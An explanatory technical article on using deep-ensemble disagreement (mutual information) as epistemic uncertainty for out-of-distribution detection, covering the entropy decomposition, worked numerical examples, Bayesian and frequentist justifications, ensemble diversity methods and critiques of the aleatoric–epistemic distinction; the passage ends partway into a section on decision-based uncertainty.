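# Ensemble Disagreement as Epistemic Uncertainty for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs

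## What ensemble disagreement measures

Ensemble disagreement is the degree to which several machine-learning models, trained on the same data, give different predictions for the same input. For classifiers, the usual measure is the mutual information (MI) between the predicted label and the choice of model. Many researchers interpret MI as epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty from missing knowledge. They use it to tell out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data, from in-distribution (ID) ones.

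### Classifiers and deep ensembles

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and produces one number for each class in its training data. A final step, the softmax, makes these numbers positive and scales them to sum to 1, so people read them as probabilities. A network trained on photographs of cats and dogs might output 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". If it is given a chest X-ray, its outputs for "cat" and "dog" must still sum to 1, and it can output 0.99 for "cat".

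Classifiers can assign high probabilities to wrong answers even on ordinary test images. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet misclassified, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83% probability and the other as a stone wall with 88%.

The X-ray is an example of far OOD, an input that plainly does not resemble the training data. A photograph of a wolf would be near OOD: neither a cat nor a dog, but close to the training images in most respects. (The line between near and far is informal.)

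A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, its members, that train on the same full dataset and differ only in random initialisation and data order. Its prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles as a way to estimate uncertainty in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, and recommended five members by default. They also tried bagging, an older practice in which each member trains on its own random resample of the data, and found that it made performance worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks tend to do better with more data.

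### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain the two usual categories of uncertainty by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may put the odds at 50–50 both times. A dictionary settles the second question, but no amount of study settles the first. Doubt about the coin is aleatoric uncertainty, which people attribute to chance or ambiguity in the data itself. Doubt about the word is epistemic uncertainty, which people attribute to missing knowledge and often define as the part that more data would remove.

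A user cannot tell which of these situations holds from a single network's output of 0.5. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's words, ordinary training yields "no information about the confidence in these probabilities". Researchers use ensembles in the hope that the spread of the members' predictions will provide that information.

### The decomposition

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a prediction p over several labels y, it is

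H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where the sum runs over the labels. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and it is largest when every label has the same probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an even split between two labels has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Some authors take logarithms to base 2 and report bits instead, which changes the scale and nothing else.

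In an ensemble of M members, pₘ is the prediction of member m and q is the average of all M predictions. Three quantities follow.

- Total entropy is H(q), the entropy of the averaged prediction. Researchers read it as total uncertainty.
- Average entropy is (1/M) Σ H(pₘ), the mean of the members' own entropies. Its usual reading is aleatoric uncertainty.
- MI is total entropy minus average entropy. Its usual reading is epistemic uncertainty.

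So, by construction:

total entropy = average entropy + MI.

Under the usual readings, the entropy of a single member's prediction is uncertainty about the label according to that network, because choosing one member removes any doubt about which network to use. Averaging this entropy over all members gives the aleatoric part, and any additional entropy in the averaged prediction must come from differences between networks. Whether uncertainty really divides this way is disputed. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the division "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data" in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

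The arithmetic itself is not in dispute, and a second form of it makes the link with disagreement plain. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. To bring it in, write out MI in full:

MI = −Σ q(y) log q(y) + (1/M) Σₘ Σ pₘ(y) log pₘ(y).

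Since q is the average of the members' predictions, one can replace the q(y) that stands in front of the first logarithm by (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y). Both terms are then averages over members of sums weighted by pₘ(y), and they combine into

MI = (1/M) Σₘ Σ pₘ(y) log [pₘ(y) / q(y)] = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖q).

MI is therefore the members' mean KL divergence from the averaged prediction. It is zero exactly when all the members give the same probabilities, whatever those probabilities are. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined disagreement in a footnote as the sum of these divergences, which is M times MI and so ranks inputs the same way.

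Some papers use the variance of the members' probabilities instead of mutual information (MI). In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) showed that this variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of MI. This would explain why the two measures tend to behave alike.

### Four members and two classes

The table shows an example with four ensemble members and two classes, A and B. It lists the probability that each member assigns to A, and the resulting quantities in nats.

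| Members' probabilities for A | Total entropy | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

When half the members assign 0.99 to one class and the other half assign 0.99 to the other, the average prediction is 0.5 for each class, so total entropy is 0.693, the same as when every member assigns 0.5. But each member's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.056, so MI is 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637. The KL form gives the same result, since each member's divergence from the average is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637.

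MI depends on how far apart the probabilities are, which a vote count doesn't measure. If two members assign 0.7 to A and the other two assign 0.3, the vote split and the total entropy of 0.693 are the same as before. But average entropy rises to 0.611, so MI falls to 0.082, about an eighth of its value for the confident camps.

One can also read MI as the information that the true label would give about which member to trust. If the four members are equally likely to be the right model, the uncertainty about which one is right is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. In the confident camps case, if the true label is A, Bayes' rule gives the two members that favoured A weights of 0.495 each and the other two 0.005 each. The entropy of those weights is 0.749 nats, a drop of 0.637, which equals the MI.

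If all four members assign 0.99 to A, no label can change their weights. Even the label B, which would show that all four were badly wrong, would count against each of them equally. MI measures only how much we can expect to learn about which of these members to favor, so it does not detect an error they all share.

This leaves two situations in which MI is low although the input may be unfamiliar. In the first row of the table, the members all give similar, spread-out predictions (agreement in doubt), so total entropy is high. A detector based on MI misses an OOD input that produces this pattern, but one based on total entropy can still catch it. In the last row, the members all give high probability to the same label (confident agreement), so total entropy is low too and both detectors miss an OOD input.

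Ensemble members are sometimes right to agree that an input is uncertain. Smith and Gal give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Such an image has high total entropy and low MI, so a detector that used total entropy would raise a false alarm. MI is meant to stay low on such images, but the same pattern of predictions can also arise on an out-of-distribution input.

When ensemble members confidently agree on an OOD input, their disagreement can't be used to detect it. Smith and Gal point out that MI cannot exceed total entropy, because average entropy is never negative, so low total entropy forces low MI. They were studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. An attack that raises the probability of a wrong class also lowers total entropy, and with it the maximum possible MI. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found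 a milder case when they trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then showed it letters. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

### From a score to a detector

Turning any of these quantities into an OOD detector takes few steps.

1. Train the ensemble, and set aside some ID inputs that no member has seen.
2. Compute the score, for instance MI, for each of those inputs.
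3. Choose a threshold that most of them fall below. A common choice lets 95% of them through.
4. Compute the score for each new input, and flag the input as OOD if its score exceeds the threshold.

Researchers can set the threshold without OOD examples, but they need such examples to measure how well the detector works. They therefore use a second dataset to stand in for the unfamiliar inputs and compare the scores on the two datasets.

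The most common summary of that comparison is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input above a random ID input, with ties counting as half. A value of 50% corresponds to chance, and 100% means that every OOD input scores above every ID input. Only the order of the scores matters, so a detector can have a high AUROC even if all its scores are tiny.

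FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where a "positive" is an input accepted as ID. For example, if a test uses 1,000 inputs of each kind and the threshold accepts 950 ID inputs and 300 OOD inputs, FPR@95 is 30%.

Detectors that match on one of the two metrics can differ widely on the other. A detector that scores 80% of OOD inputs above every ID input and the remaining 20% below every ID input has an AUROC of 80% and an FPR@95 of 20%. A second detector that scores every OOD input just above 80% of the ID inputs also has an AUROC of 80%, but a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs accepts all the OOD inputs too, so its FPR@95 is 100%. If ensemble members confidently agreed on some OOD inputs, those inputs would score like the first detector's lowest 20%, and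 any threshold strict enough to reject them would also reject every ID input.

### Where the measure came from

The measure began as a tool for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people should label next. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to pick the example whose label would most reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters, an idea they traced to the statistician Dennis Lindley's work in 1956. That reduction is hard to compute directly because there are many parameters (in their case, infinitely many) and the model must be updated separately for each possible label of each candidate example.

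Houlsby and colleagues noticed that the expected reduction in parameter entropy equals the mutual information between the label and the parameters. Because mutual information is symmetric, it can be computed instead from the entropies of predicted labels, which are easy to get. The best example to label is then one where the model's overall prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings give confident predictions. They called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, and applied it to Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that place probabilities on whole functions, and not to neural networks.

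Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles separately, presenting them as a non-Bayesian method. They defined disagreement, but in their tests on unfamiliar classes they measured the total entropy of the averaged prediction, which rose as the ensemble grew.

The explicit split into aleatoric and epistemic parts entered deep learning through Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed set. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) stated the split for regression, where the output is a continuous number, using both entropies and variances. They also showed that their epistemic term is the quantity that active learning seeks to maximise. On two of their three toy problems, choosing data by MI gave clearly better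 predictions than choosing it by total entropy. On the third, where the two quantities rose together, the results were about equal.

Smith and Gal then set out the decomposition for classifiers. Their formulas use several predictions from one network, made with dropout, which switches off random units at each pass. They also pointed out failures of dropout and proposed ensembles of probabilistic models to improve the uncertainty estimates. The same formula applies to a deep ensemble, with members in place of dropout samples. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes the result as the mutual information between the predicted class and the member's index, treating the members as samples from all the networks the training procedure could have produced.

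In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg described the decomposition as standard in both active learning and OOD detection, but the two tasks use it differently. Active learning acts on the highest scores in a pool of candidates, and if a useful example scores low, some labelling effort is wasted. An OOD detector also acts on low scores, because it accepts an input when the score is low.

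## Why missing data should make an ensemble disagree

A detector that accepts inputs with low MI is safe only if MI is reliably high where training data are missing. The argument that MI should be high there has four steps.

1. Training data rule out functions. A neural network can represent an enormous range of functions from inputs to probabilities, and training favours those that fit the labelled examples.
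2. Where there are no examples, many functions remain. Two networks that agree on every training photograph of a cat or a dog can still differ on a chest X-ray, because no label there counts against either of them.
3. Random differences in training lead the members to different functions from the remaining set.
4. Members should therefore agree near the training data and disagree away from them, so disagreement marks missing data.

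Ensemble disagreement is appealing partly because nobody has to specify in advance what an unfamiliar input looks like. The argument also explains why MI should stay low on ambiguous inputs. If the training set contains many digits that could be a 1 or a 7, some labeled 1 and others labeled 7, every member has to learn roughly the same probabilities for the two labels to fit them.

### Five networks and a gap in the data

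Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) give a simple demonstration in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. Each input is a single number, and each label is 0 or 1. Both labels occur for inputs near −4 and near 4, and there are no training data between −2 and 2. The team trained five networks on these data and compared three scores.

| Score | Near −4 and 4 (ambiguous labels) | Between −2 and 2 (no data) |
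|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | High | Low, high or in between, depending on the network |
| Total entropy of the ensemble | High | High |
| MI of the ensemble | Low | High |

Only MI identifies the gap. A single network's entropy is reliably high at the ambiguous points, but in the gap it varies from one trained network to another.

This inconsistency follows from the decomposition. Suppose an ambiguous input and an OOD input have the same total entropy, but the OOD input has higher MI. The members' average entropy is total entropy minus MI, so it is lower for the OOD input. At least one member must then have lower entropy on the OOD input than on the ambiguous one, and a detector that used only this member's entropy would rank the ambiguous input as more likely to be OOD.

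The demonstration shows the argument can work, but the result depends on the problem. On another toy dataset, whose two classes form interleaved half-moons, Mukhoti and colleagues' ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes.

### Members as samples from a posterior

Bayesian statistics makes the argument more precise. It starts from a prior p(w), which assigns a probability to every setting w of the network's weights before any data arrive. The training data D then turn the prior into a posterior:

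p(w | D) ∝ p(w) · Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w).

Conditioning on the training data raises the probability of weights that fit the observed labels well and lowers the probability of the rest. The Bayesian prediction for a new input averages the network's predictions over all weights, in proportion to their posterior probability. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so the members of a deep ensemble are used in place of samples from the posterior. The mutual information (MI) computed from their predictions estimates the MI between the label and the weights.

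This reading treats ensemble members as samples from the posterior, but ordinary training draws them from a distribution that need not match it. Training pushes each network towards a peak of the posterior, whereas true samples would also fall on the slopes around it. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, point out that ensemble training leaves out the random noise that certain sampling methods add at every step to reach the right distribution.

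The members must also compute different functions, not just have different weights. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions. Reading disagreement as epistemic uncertainty assumes that some setting of the weights gives the true label probabilities. If none does, the posterior can concentrate on a wrong function, so that the members agree on wrong predictions.

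### A frequentist account

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a more recent, frequentist explanation that does not assume members are posterior samples. They treat the true parameters as fixed and ask how much a fitted model would change if someone collected the data again.

They begin with Bayesian MI and show that, for a large number n of training examples,

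MI ≈ (1/2n) Σₖ σₖ² / pₖ,

where pₖ is the true probability of class k at the input in question and σₖ²/n is the variance of the model's prediction for that class. With two classes this becomes V / (2p(1 − p)), where V is the variance of the predicted probability. The earlier example in which two members assign 0.7 to a class and two assign 0.3 has V = 0.04 and p = 0.5, so the formula gives 0.08, close to the exact 0.082. For the confident camps at 0.99 and 0.01 it gives 0.48 instead of 0.637, so it is accurate only when disagreement is small.

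The variance term combines how strongly the prediction at this input depends on each parameter with the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how tightly the training data determine the parameters. MI is high when the prediction depends on parameters that the data determine poorly, which is what "missing data" means here. The formula doesn't include the distance between the input and the training data, so MI will be low for an unfamiliar input if its prediction depends only on well-determined parameters.

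The formula also implies that MI falls in proportion to 1/n. Measurements by Mukhoti and colleagues allow a rough check. They trained five-member ensembles on different amounts of data from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and averaged MI over the test images. The average was 0.457 with 10% of the training data, 0.225 with 20% and 0.048 with all of it, very close to the predicted rate. The rate did not hold on a set of handwritten digits with many ambiguous examples, where MI fell only from 0.048 to 0.029 while the training data grew tenfold.

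Jain and Bates estimate MI without a posterior by using the bootstrap, which refits a model many times on randomly altered versions of its dataset. Their version gives every example a random weight, so each network still trains on all the data, unlike in bagging. They prove that the MI among the refitted models approaches the Bayesian MI as n grows.

Refitted networks differ both because their data weights differ and because their random seeds differ. Let p(d, s) be the prediction of the network with data weights d and seed s, let q(d) be the average of these predictions over seeds, and let q be the average over everything. Then

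bootstrap MI = [H(q) − mean of H(q(d))] + [mean of H(q(d)) − mean of H(p(d, s))].

The left bracket is the part due to data sampling, and the right bracket is the part due to training randomness. The MI of a deep ensemble has the same form as the right bracket, except that all its members train on the original dataset.

Jain and Bates measured both parts in four settings. In each, they trained one ordinary ensemble, plus another of the same size on each of several reweighted datasets, so the settings with ten-member ensembles needed 110 networks. The ratios below are slopes of lines fitted across the test inputs.

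| Training data | Model | Members | Data sampling ÷ training randomness | Ensemble MI ÷ training randomness | Rank correlation of ensemble MI with training randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | ResNet-18 from scratch | 10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet, 1.28 million photographs | ResNet-18 from scratch | 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| ISIC 2016, 900 skin-lesion images | Small network on pretrained features | 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
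| AG News, 120,000 articles | Fine-tuned TinyBERT | 10 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Training randomness was the larger part of the full bootstrap estimate every time, and an ordinary ensemble captured most of that part. Together, the ratios suggest that ensemble MI is roughly 55% to 80% of the full estimate. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles succeed because they capture most of an estimate that is correct for large n.

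However, the proof assumes that only one setting of the parameters fits best and that training finds it, so the seed should hardly matter when n is large. In the experiments, the seed mattered more than the data sampling, so these networks do not meet the proof's assumptions. The theorem therefore does not cover the variation caused by the seed, which is what ensembles measure. Jain and Bates acknowledge that assumptions such as a unique best setting "can certainly appear tenuous" for deep networks.

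The CIFAR-10 subsets are better evidence that disagreement from training randomness can indicate missing data. All members of each ensemble trained on the same subset, so their disagreement came entirely from training randomness, and it still shrank as the subset grew. But this result and the four settings in the table all use ordinary test sets, so they show how MI behaves on ID inputs and don't test whether it rises on OOD ones.

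### Making members differ on purpose

Nothing in ordinary training ensures that members learn different functions. According to D'Angelo and Fortuin, the members' diversity depends on random initial weights, noise from processing the data in small batches, and the number of distinct solutions that training can reach. Several methods add diversity deliberately.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes this problem in agents that learn from rewards. If an agent has never received a reward, every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, including in situations the agent has never encountered. The members then agree because nothing in the data makes them differ, so the agent has no incentive to explore.

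Their remedy is to make each member the sum of two networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other trains until the sum fits the data. At the training inputs, the trainable networks cancel out the differences between the fixed ones. Elsewhere nothing forces them to, so the differences can remain.

Anchoring is a related method that works on the weights. During training, each member pays a penalty for moving its weights θ away from its own random draw θ̃ from the prior. In the version that Osband and colleagues analyse, each member minimises

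Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (σ²/λ) ‖θ̃ − θ‖²,

where ỹᵢ is the training target with fresh random noise added, σ² is the variance of that noise and λ is the variance of the prior. They prove that for linear models with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, each minimiser is an exact sample from the posterior. The same holds for the version with a fixed random function.

Suppose a model with two weights predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example. The data contain no information about θ₂. A standard penalty that pulls weights towards zero sets θ₂ to zero in every member, so all the members ignore x₂, even when it is large. With anchoring, each member's θ₂ stays at its own random draw, so the members disagree more as x₂ grows.

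Without a penalty, gradient descent would leave θ₂ at its initial value, so the initialisation would act as an accidental prior. Osband and colleagues suggest that their fixed networks help separate this role from the other purpose of initial weights, which is to make training go well. In their experiments, agents explored clearly better with fixed random functions than with anchoring or with ensembles that had no prior, but good exploration does not guarantee good OOD detection.

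D'Angelo and Fortuin's repulsive ensembles make members interact while they train. The method measures the similarity of two members with a kernel,

k(wᵢ, wⱼ) = exp(−‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² / h),

which is 1 for identical weights and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that h sets. At each training step, one term moves a member towards a better fit, and another moves it away from members with similar weights. If the second term has the right form, the members converge to the true posterior as their number goes to infinity.

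Repulsion between weights can produce ensemble members that have different weights but make the same predictions. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried repulsion between the members' outputs. They could not compare outputs on all possible inputs, so they used batches of training data. How much the members disagree on other inputs still depends on how the networks generalise.

On a regression problem with two clusters of training points, ordinary ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between weights failed to show the uncertainty between the clusters. Ensembles with repulsion between outputs did show it, and their uncertainty estimates were close to those of a slow but accurate sampling method. The ordinary ensembles' failure contrasts with Mukhoti and colleagues' demonstration, although in both cases the missing data lay in a gap between observed points.

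The results on images were mixed. When ensembles were trained on clothing images and handwritten digits were the OOD inputs, repulsion between outputs raised the AUROC of total entropy from 95.8% to about 97%. When they were trained on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers were the OOD inputs, repulsion raised the AUROC of a disagreement score from 73.6% to about 75.5% but lowered the AUROC of total entropy from 84.3% to about 79%. The ordinary ensemble's total entropy was the best detector on that pair.

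### Why the prior matters

These methods are meant to bring ensembles closer to a Bayesian posterior, on the assumption that a true posterior would detect OOD inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) dispute that assumption in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. They consider a model that allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. The data come from g and cover a limited range. Once there are enough data to identify g, no uncertainty remains about which function is right, so exact Bayesian inference gives an MI of zero at every input, including those outside that range.

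So missing data leave many functions open only if the prior allows functions to agree in one region and differ in another. A Gaussian process shows this clearly, because its kernel states how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. The popular RBF kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²),

depends only on distance and fades to zero beyond a few multiples of the length l. Take a single training point with no noise. At distance d from it, the remaining variance is 1 − exp(−d²/l²), as a share of the prior variance. That is 0 at the point itself, 63% at distance l and 98% at distance 2l. A model with this prior does what the argument from missing data says it should.

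Common neural networks imply different priors. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, it becomes a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the architecture, so exact inference is possible. With the widely used ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, the kernel depends on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. If such a network has no constant (bias) terms, doubling the input doubles the output. One exact observation then determines the function at every positive multiple of that input, however far away.

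D'Angelo and Henning ran exact inference with several kernels on two clusters of training points. The kernels derived from common architectures gave uncertainties that did not reflect where the data lay, and results from networks of ordinary width were consistent with this. Some less common choices, such as a cosine activation, produce kernels similar to the RBF kernel. A more accurate posterior therefore doesn't make a better detector unless the prior is suitable. Repulsion between outputs has the advantage of letting the designer choose a prior over functions directly, such as a Gaussian process.

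A prior that suits detection may harm prediction, though. D'Angelo and Henning argue that prior knowledge improves generalisation by linking unobserved inputs to observed ones, and that the same links can remove uncertainty far from the data. For example, a model whose prior makes a pattern repeat every 24 hours can predict next year from a few days of observations. Its posterior will also have almost no uncertainty about next year, even if the pattern has changed by then.

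## Objections to dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic

It is an open question whether MI should be called "epistemic uncertainty", even with a suitable prior and an exact posterior. Critics argue that MI is a poor measure of ignorance, that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each cover several quantities, and that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the usual measure of it. Better training would not resolve these objections, because they apply to exact Bayesian inference as much as to ensembles.

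### Does MI measure ignorance?

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2023) lists properties that measures of uncertainty should have and checks whether entropy and mutual information have them. With two classes, A and B, the paper represents a model's uncertainty about an input's class as a distribution over the probability of A. In an ensemble, this distribution is the spread of the probabilities that the members assign to A. Three of the properties matter most here.

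- Ignorance: epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when every probability of A from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
- Spread: moving the predictions further apart without changing their average raises epistemic and total uncertainty. (A weaker version only forbids a fall.)
- Shift: moving all the predictions by the same amount leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged.

MI violates the ignorance axiom. If every probability of A from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average prediction is 0.5 and total entropy is 0.693 nats. The average entropy of the predictions is exactly 0.5 nats, so MI, the difference, is only 0.193. If half the members instead assign 0 to A and the other half assign 1, average entropy is zero and MI is 0.693. MI is therefore less than a third as large when every probability is still possible as when only two are. Average entropy, the supposedly aleatoric part, makes up 72% of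 total uncertainty in the first case, although there is no evidence that the labels involve any chance.

This happens because MI measures how much we would learn from the true label about which member to trust. One label is enough to identify the members to trust when they split between 0 and 1, but when their values cover the whole range, it favours some members over others and leaves most of them plausible.

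MI also violates the shift axiom. Two members at 0.4 and 0.6 give an MI of 0.020, while two members at 0.05 and 0.25, equally far apart, give 0.042. Jain and Bates's approximation, V / (2p(1 − p)), shows why. The variance V is 0.01 in both cases, but the denominator is 0.5 for the first pair and about 0.26 for the second. (Wimmer and colleagues' own example compares values spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 with values spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. They report an MI of 0.04 bits for one and 0.08 for the other. The second figure should be about 0.043, so the effect is much weaker there than they suggest.)

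Total entropy depends only on the average prediction, so it violates the strict version of the spread axiom. Wimmer and colleagues state that MI violates it too, but that cannot be right. When the members' predictions spread around a fixed average, total entropy stays the same while average entropy falls, because entropy is concave, and so MI rises.

Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. They argue that total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before any data arrive. If both are measured on the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even if the labels are random. Average entropy avoids this result only because it averages over predictions that may all be wrong, so it reflects epistemic uncertainty as well as randomness in the data.

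Wimmer and colleagues tested whether average entropy measures randomness in the data. They trained deep ensembles of ten networks, and a second kind of probabilistic model, on increasing fractions of two image datasets. If average entropy measured this randomness, it should have settled at a constant as the training set grew, and they expected it to approach that constant from below. In three of the four cases, it started high and fell.

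### Deriving MI from a loss

In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) reply that one should choose a loss (a penalty for bad predictions) and derive the measure of uncertainty from it, rather than pick a measure by drawing up axioms.

For classifiers, a common choice is the log loss, −ln of the probability that a prediction gave to the actual outcome. Evaluation usually draws outcomes from the true probabilities t and scores the model. Alamri and colleagues reverse the roles: they draw an outcome from a randomly chosen member and score t. Because the members' average prediction is q, the expected loss is

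−Σ q(y) ln t(y) = KL(q‖t) + H(q) = KL(q‖t) + MI + average entropy.

The last step uses the decomposition of total entropy. Alamri and colleagues call the KL term the bias. Mutual information is the variance of the predictions, as defined for log loss, and average entropy is the remaining term.

When an input's label is a fair coin toss, t assigns 0.5 to each class. If two of four members assign 0.99 to class A and the other two assign it 0.01, the expected loss is 0.693, made up of a bias of 0, an MI of 0.637 and an average entropy of 0.056. If all four assign 0.99 to A, the expected loss is still 0.693, but the bias is 0.637 and MI is 0. The error the members share now counts as bias, which can't be computed without knowing t.

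Alamri and colleagues can use this derivation to answer each axiom. MI is low for evenly spread predictions because most of them lie close to the average, and high for the two camps because they lie as far from it as possible. Shifting the predictions changes MI because equal steps in probability are not equal under the log loss, whose natural scale is the log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. On that scale, 0.4 and 0.6 are 0.81 apart, while 0.05 and 0.25 are 1.85 apart. A measure that ignores shifts would effectively require a different loss.

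The reply explains MI's behaviour well, but it does not show that MI measures ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues had already accepted the mathematics and concluded that MI measures divergence or conflict between hypotheses. Alamri and colleagues agree that it measures distance from the average prediction. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether that quantity should be called "epistemic".

### Alternatives to MI

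Replacing the log loss with squared error gives a different set of terms. For two classes, if t, q and pₘ now stand for probabilities of class A alone, the expected loss becomes

(q − t)² + variance of the pₘ + average of pₘ(1 − pₘ).

The middle term is the label-wise variance, which Sale and colleagues proposed in 2024 as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. It satisfies the shift axiom because adding a constant to every prediction does not change the variance.

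*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) offers another generalisation, which allows any proper scoring rule and compares two randomly drawn members with each other instead of comparing each member with the average. A scoring rule, such as log loss or squared error, is proper if forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting probabilities other than those they believe. With the log loss, epistemic uncertainty becomes the mean KL divergence between pairs of members. With the zero–one loss, which counts only whether the top-ranked class is correct, it becomes the expected loss in accuracy from choosing one member's top-ranked class when another member's probabilities are the true ones.

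The table gives four of these measures for the cases above.

| Members' probabilities for A | MI | Variance | Mean pairwise KL | Zero–one measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.193 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.693 | 0.25 | Infinite | 0.5 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 and 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.01 | 0.092 | 0 |

All four measures are lower for complete ignorance than for the two camps, so changing the loss fixes the behaviour under shifts but not under ignorance. Pairwise KL is infinite when one member assigns zero probability to a label to which another assigns positive probability. The zero–one measure is zero in the last row because both members predict B, which leaves no doubt about which class to pick.

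Hofman and colleagues also consider replacing the distribution over predictions with a plain set of predictions, known as a credal set, and defining epistemic uncertainty as the largest divergence between any two of them. With squared error, complete ignorance and the two camps then both get the maximum score. However, a single outlying member can determine the score. Their paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show whether any of these measures would flag OOD inputs better than MI.

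### Two words for several quantities

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that two terms cannot distinguish all the quantities researchers want to discuss: a model's uncertainty, how that uncertainty would change with more data, how well the model predicts, and how variable the data are. Researchers have used each term for several quantities.

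They find "aleatoric uncertainty" standing for four things:

- the entropy of the process that generated the training data
- the entropy of the data used for evaluation
- the average entropy of the current model's predictions
- the entropy that the predictions would have after unlimited training data.

The randomness in the training labels, the randomness in the test labels, a trained network's average entropy, and the average entropy it would have with unlimited data can all differ. Suppose people made careless mistakes when labelling cat and dog photographs for training, but the test labels are nearly perfect. The training labels then contain considerable randomness and the test labels almost none. A network trained on a few hundred of the photographs may have an average entropy that matches neither. With unlimited photographs, its predictions would reflect the annotators' mistakes if the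 network can represent the right probabilities, and would converge to something else if it cannot.

"Epistemic uncertainty" can mean the entropy of a model's parameters, the mutual information between its parameters and its predictions, or the drop in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring. Parameter entropy can be high even when the predictions are certain, because many settings of the weights give the same predictions.

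The difference between MI and the eventual drop in entropy is subtler. For the model in which every probability of A is equally likely, the MI of 0.193 is the average drop over all those probabilities, so it is only an estimate of the drop that will occur. Unlimited data will lower the model's entropy by 0.693 if the label is always A, but not at all if the label is a fair coin toss. Bickford Smith and colleagues show with very simple models that this estimate can be far off when there is little data. They add that in some published results it would have been more accurate to assume that all the current entropy would vanish.

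In a 2017 computer vision paper that helped popularize the two terms, Kendall and Gal wrote that epistemic uncertainty increases for examples outside the training data and aleatoric uncertainty does not. Bickford Smith and colleagues call such implications misleading. The decomposition allows average entropy, its aleatoric term, to rise on unfamiliar inputs, and does not guarantee that MI, its epistemic term, will rise.

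### Starting from a decision

In place of the two words, Bickford Smith and colleagues start from a decision that someone has to make and a loss that says how bad each outcome would be. The uncertainty of a prediction p is then the loss that a decision-maker who believes p expects after choosing the best available action:

h(p) = minimum over actions a of the expected value of loss(a, y), with y drawn from p.

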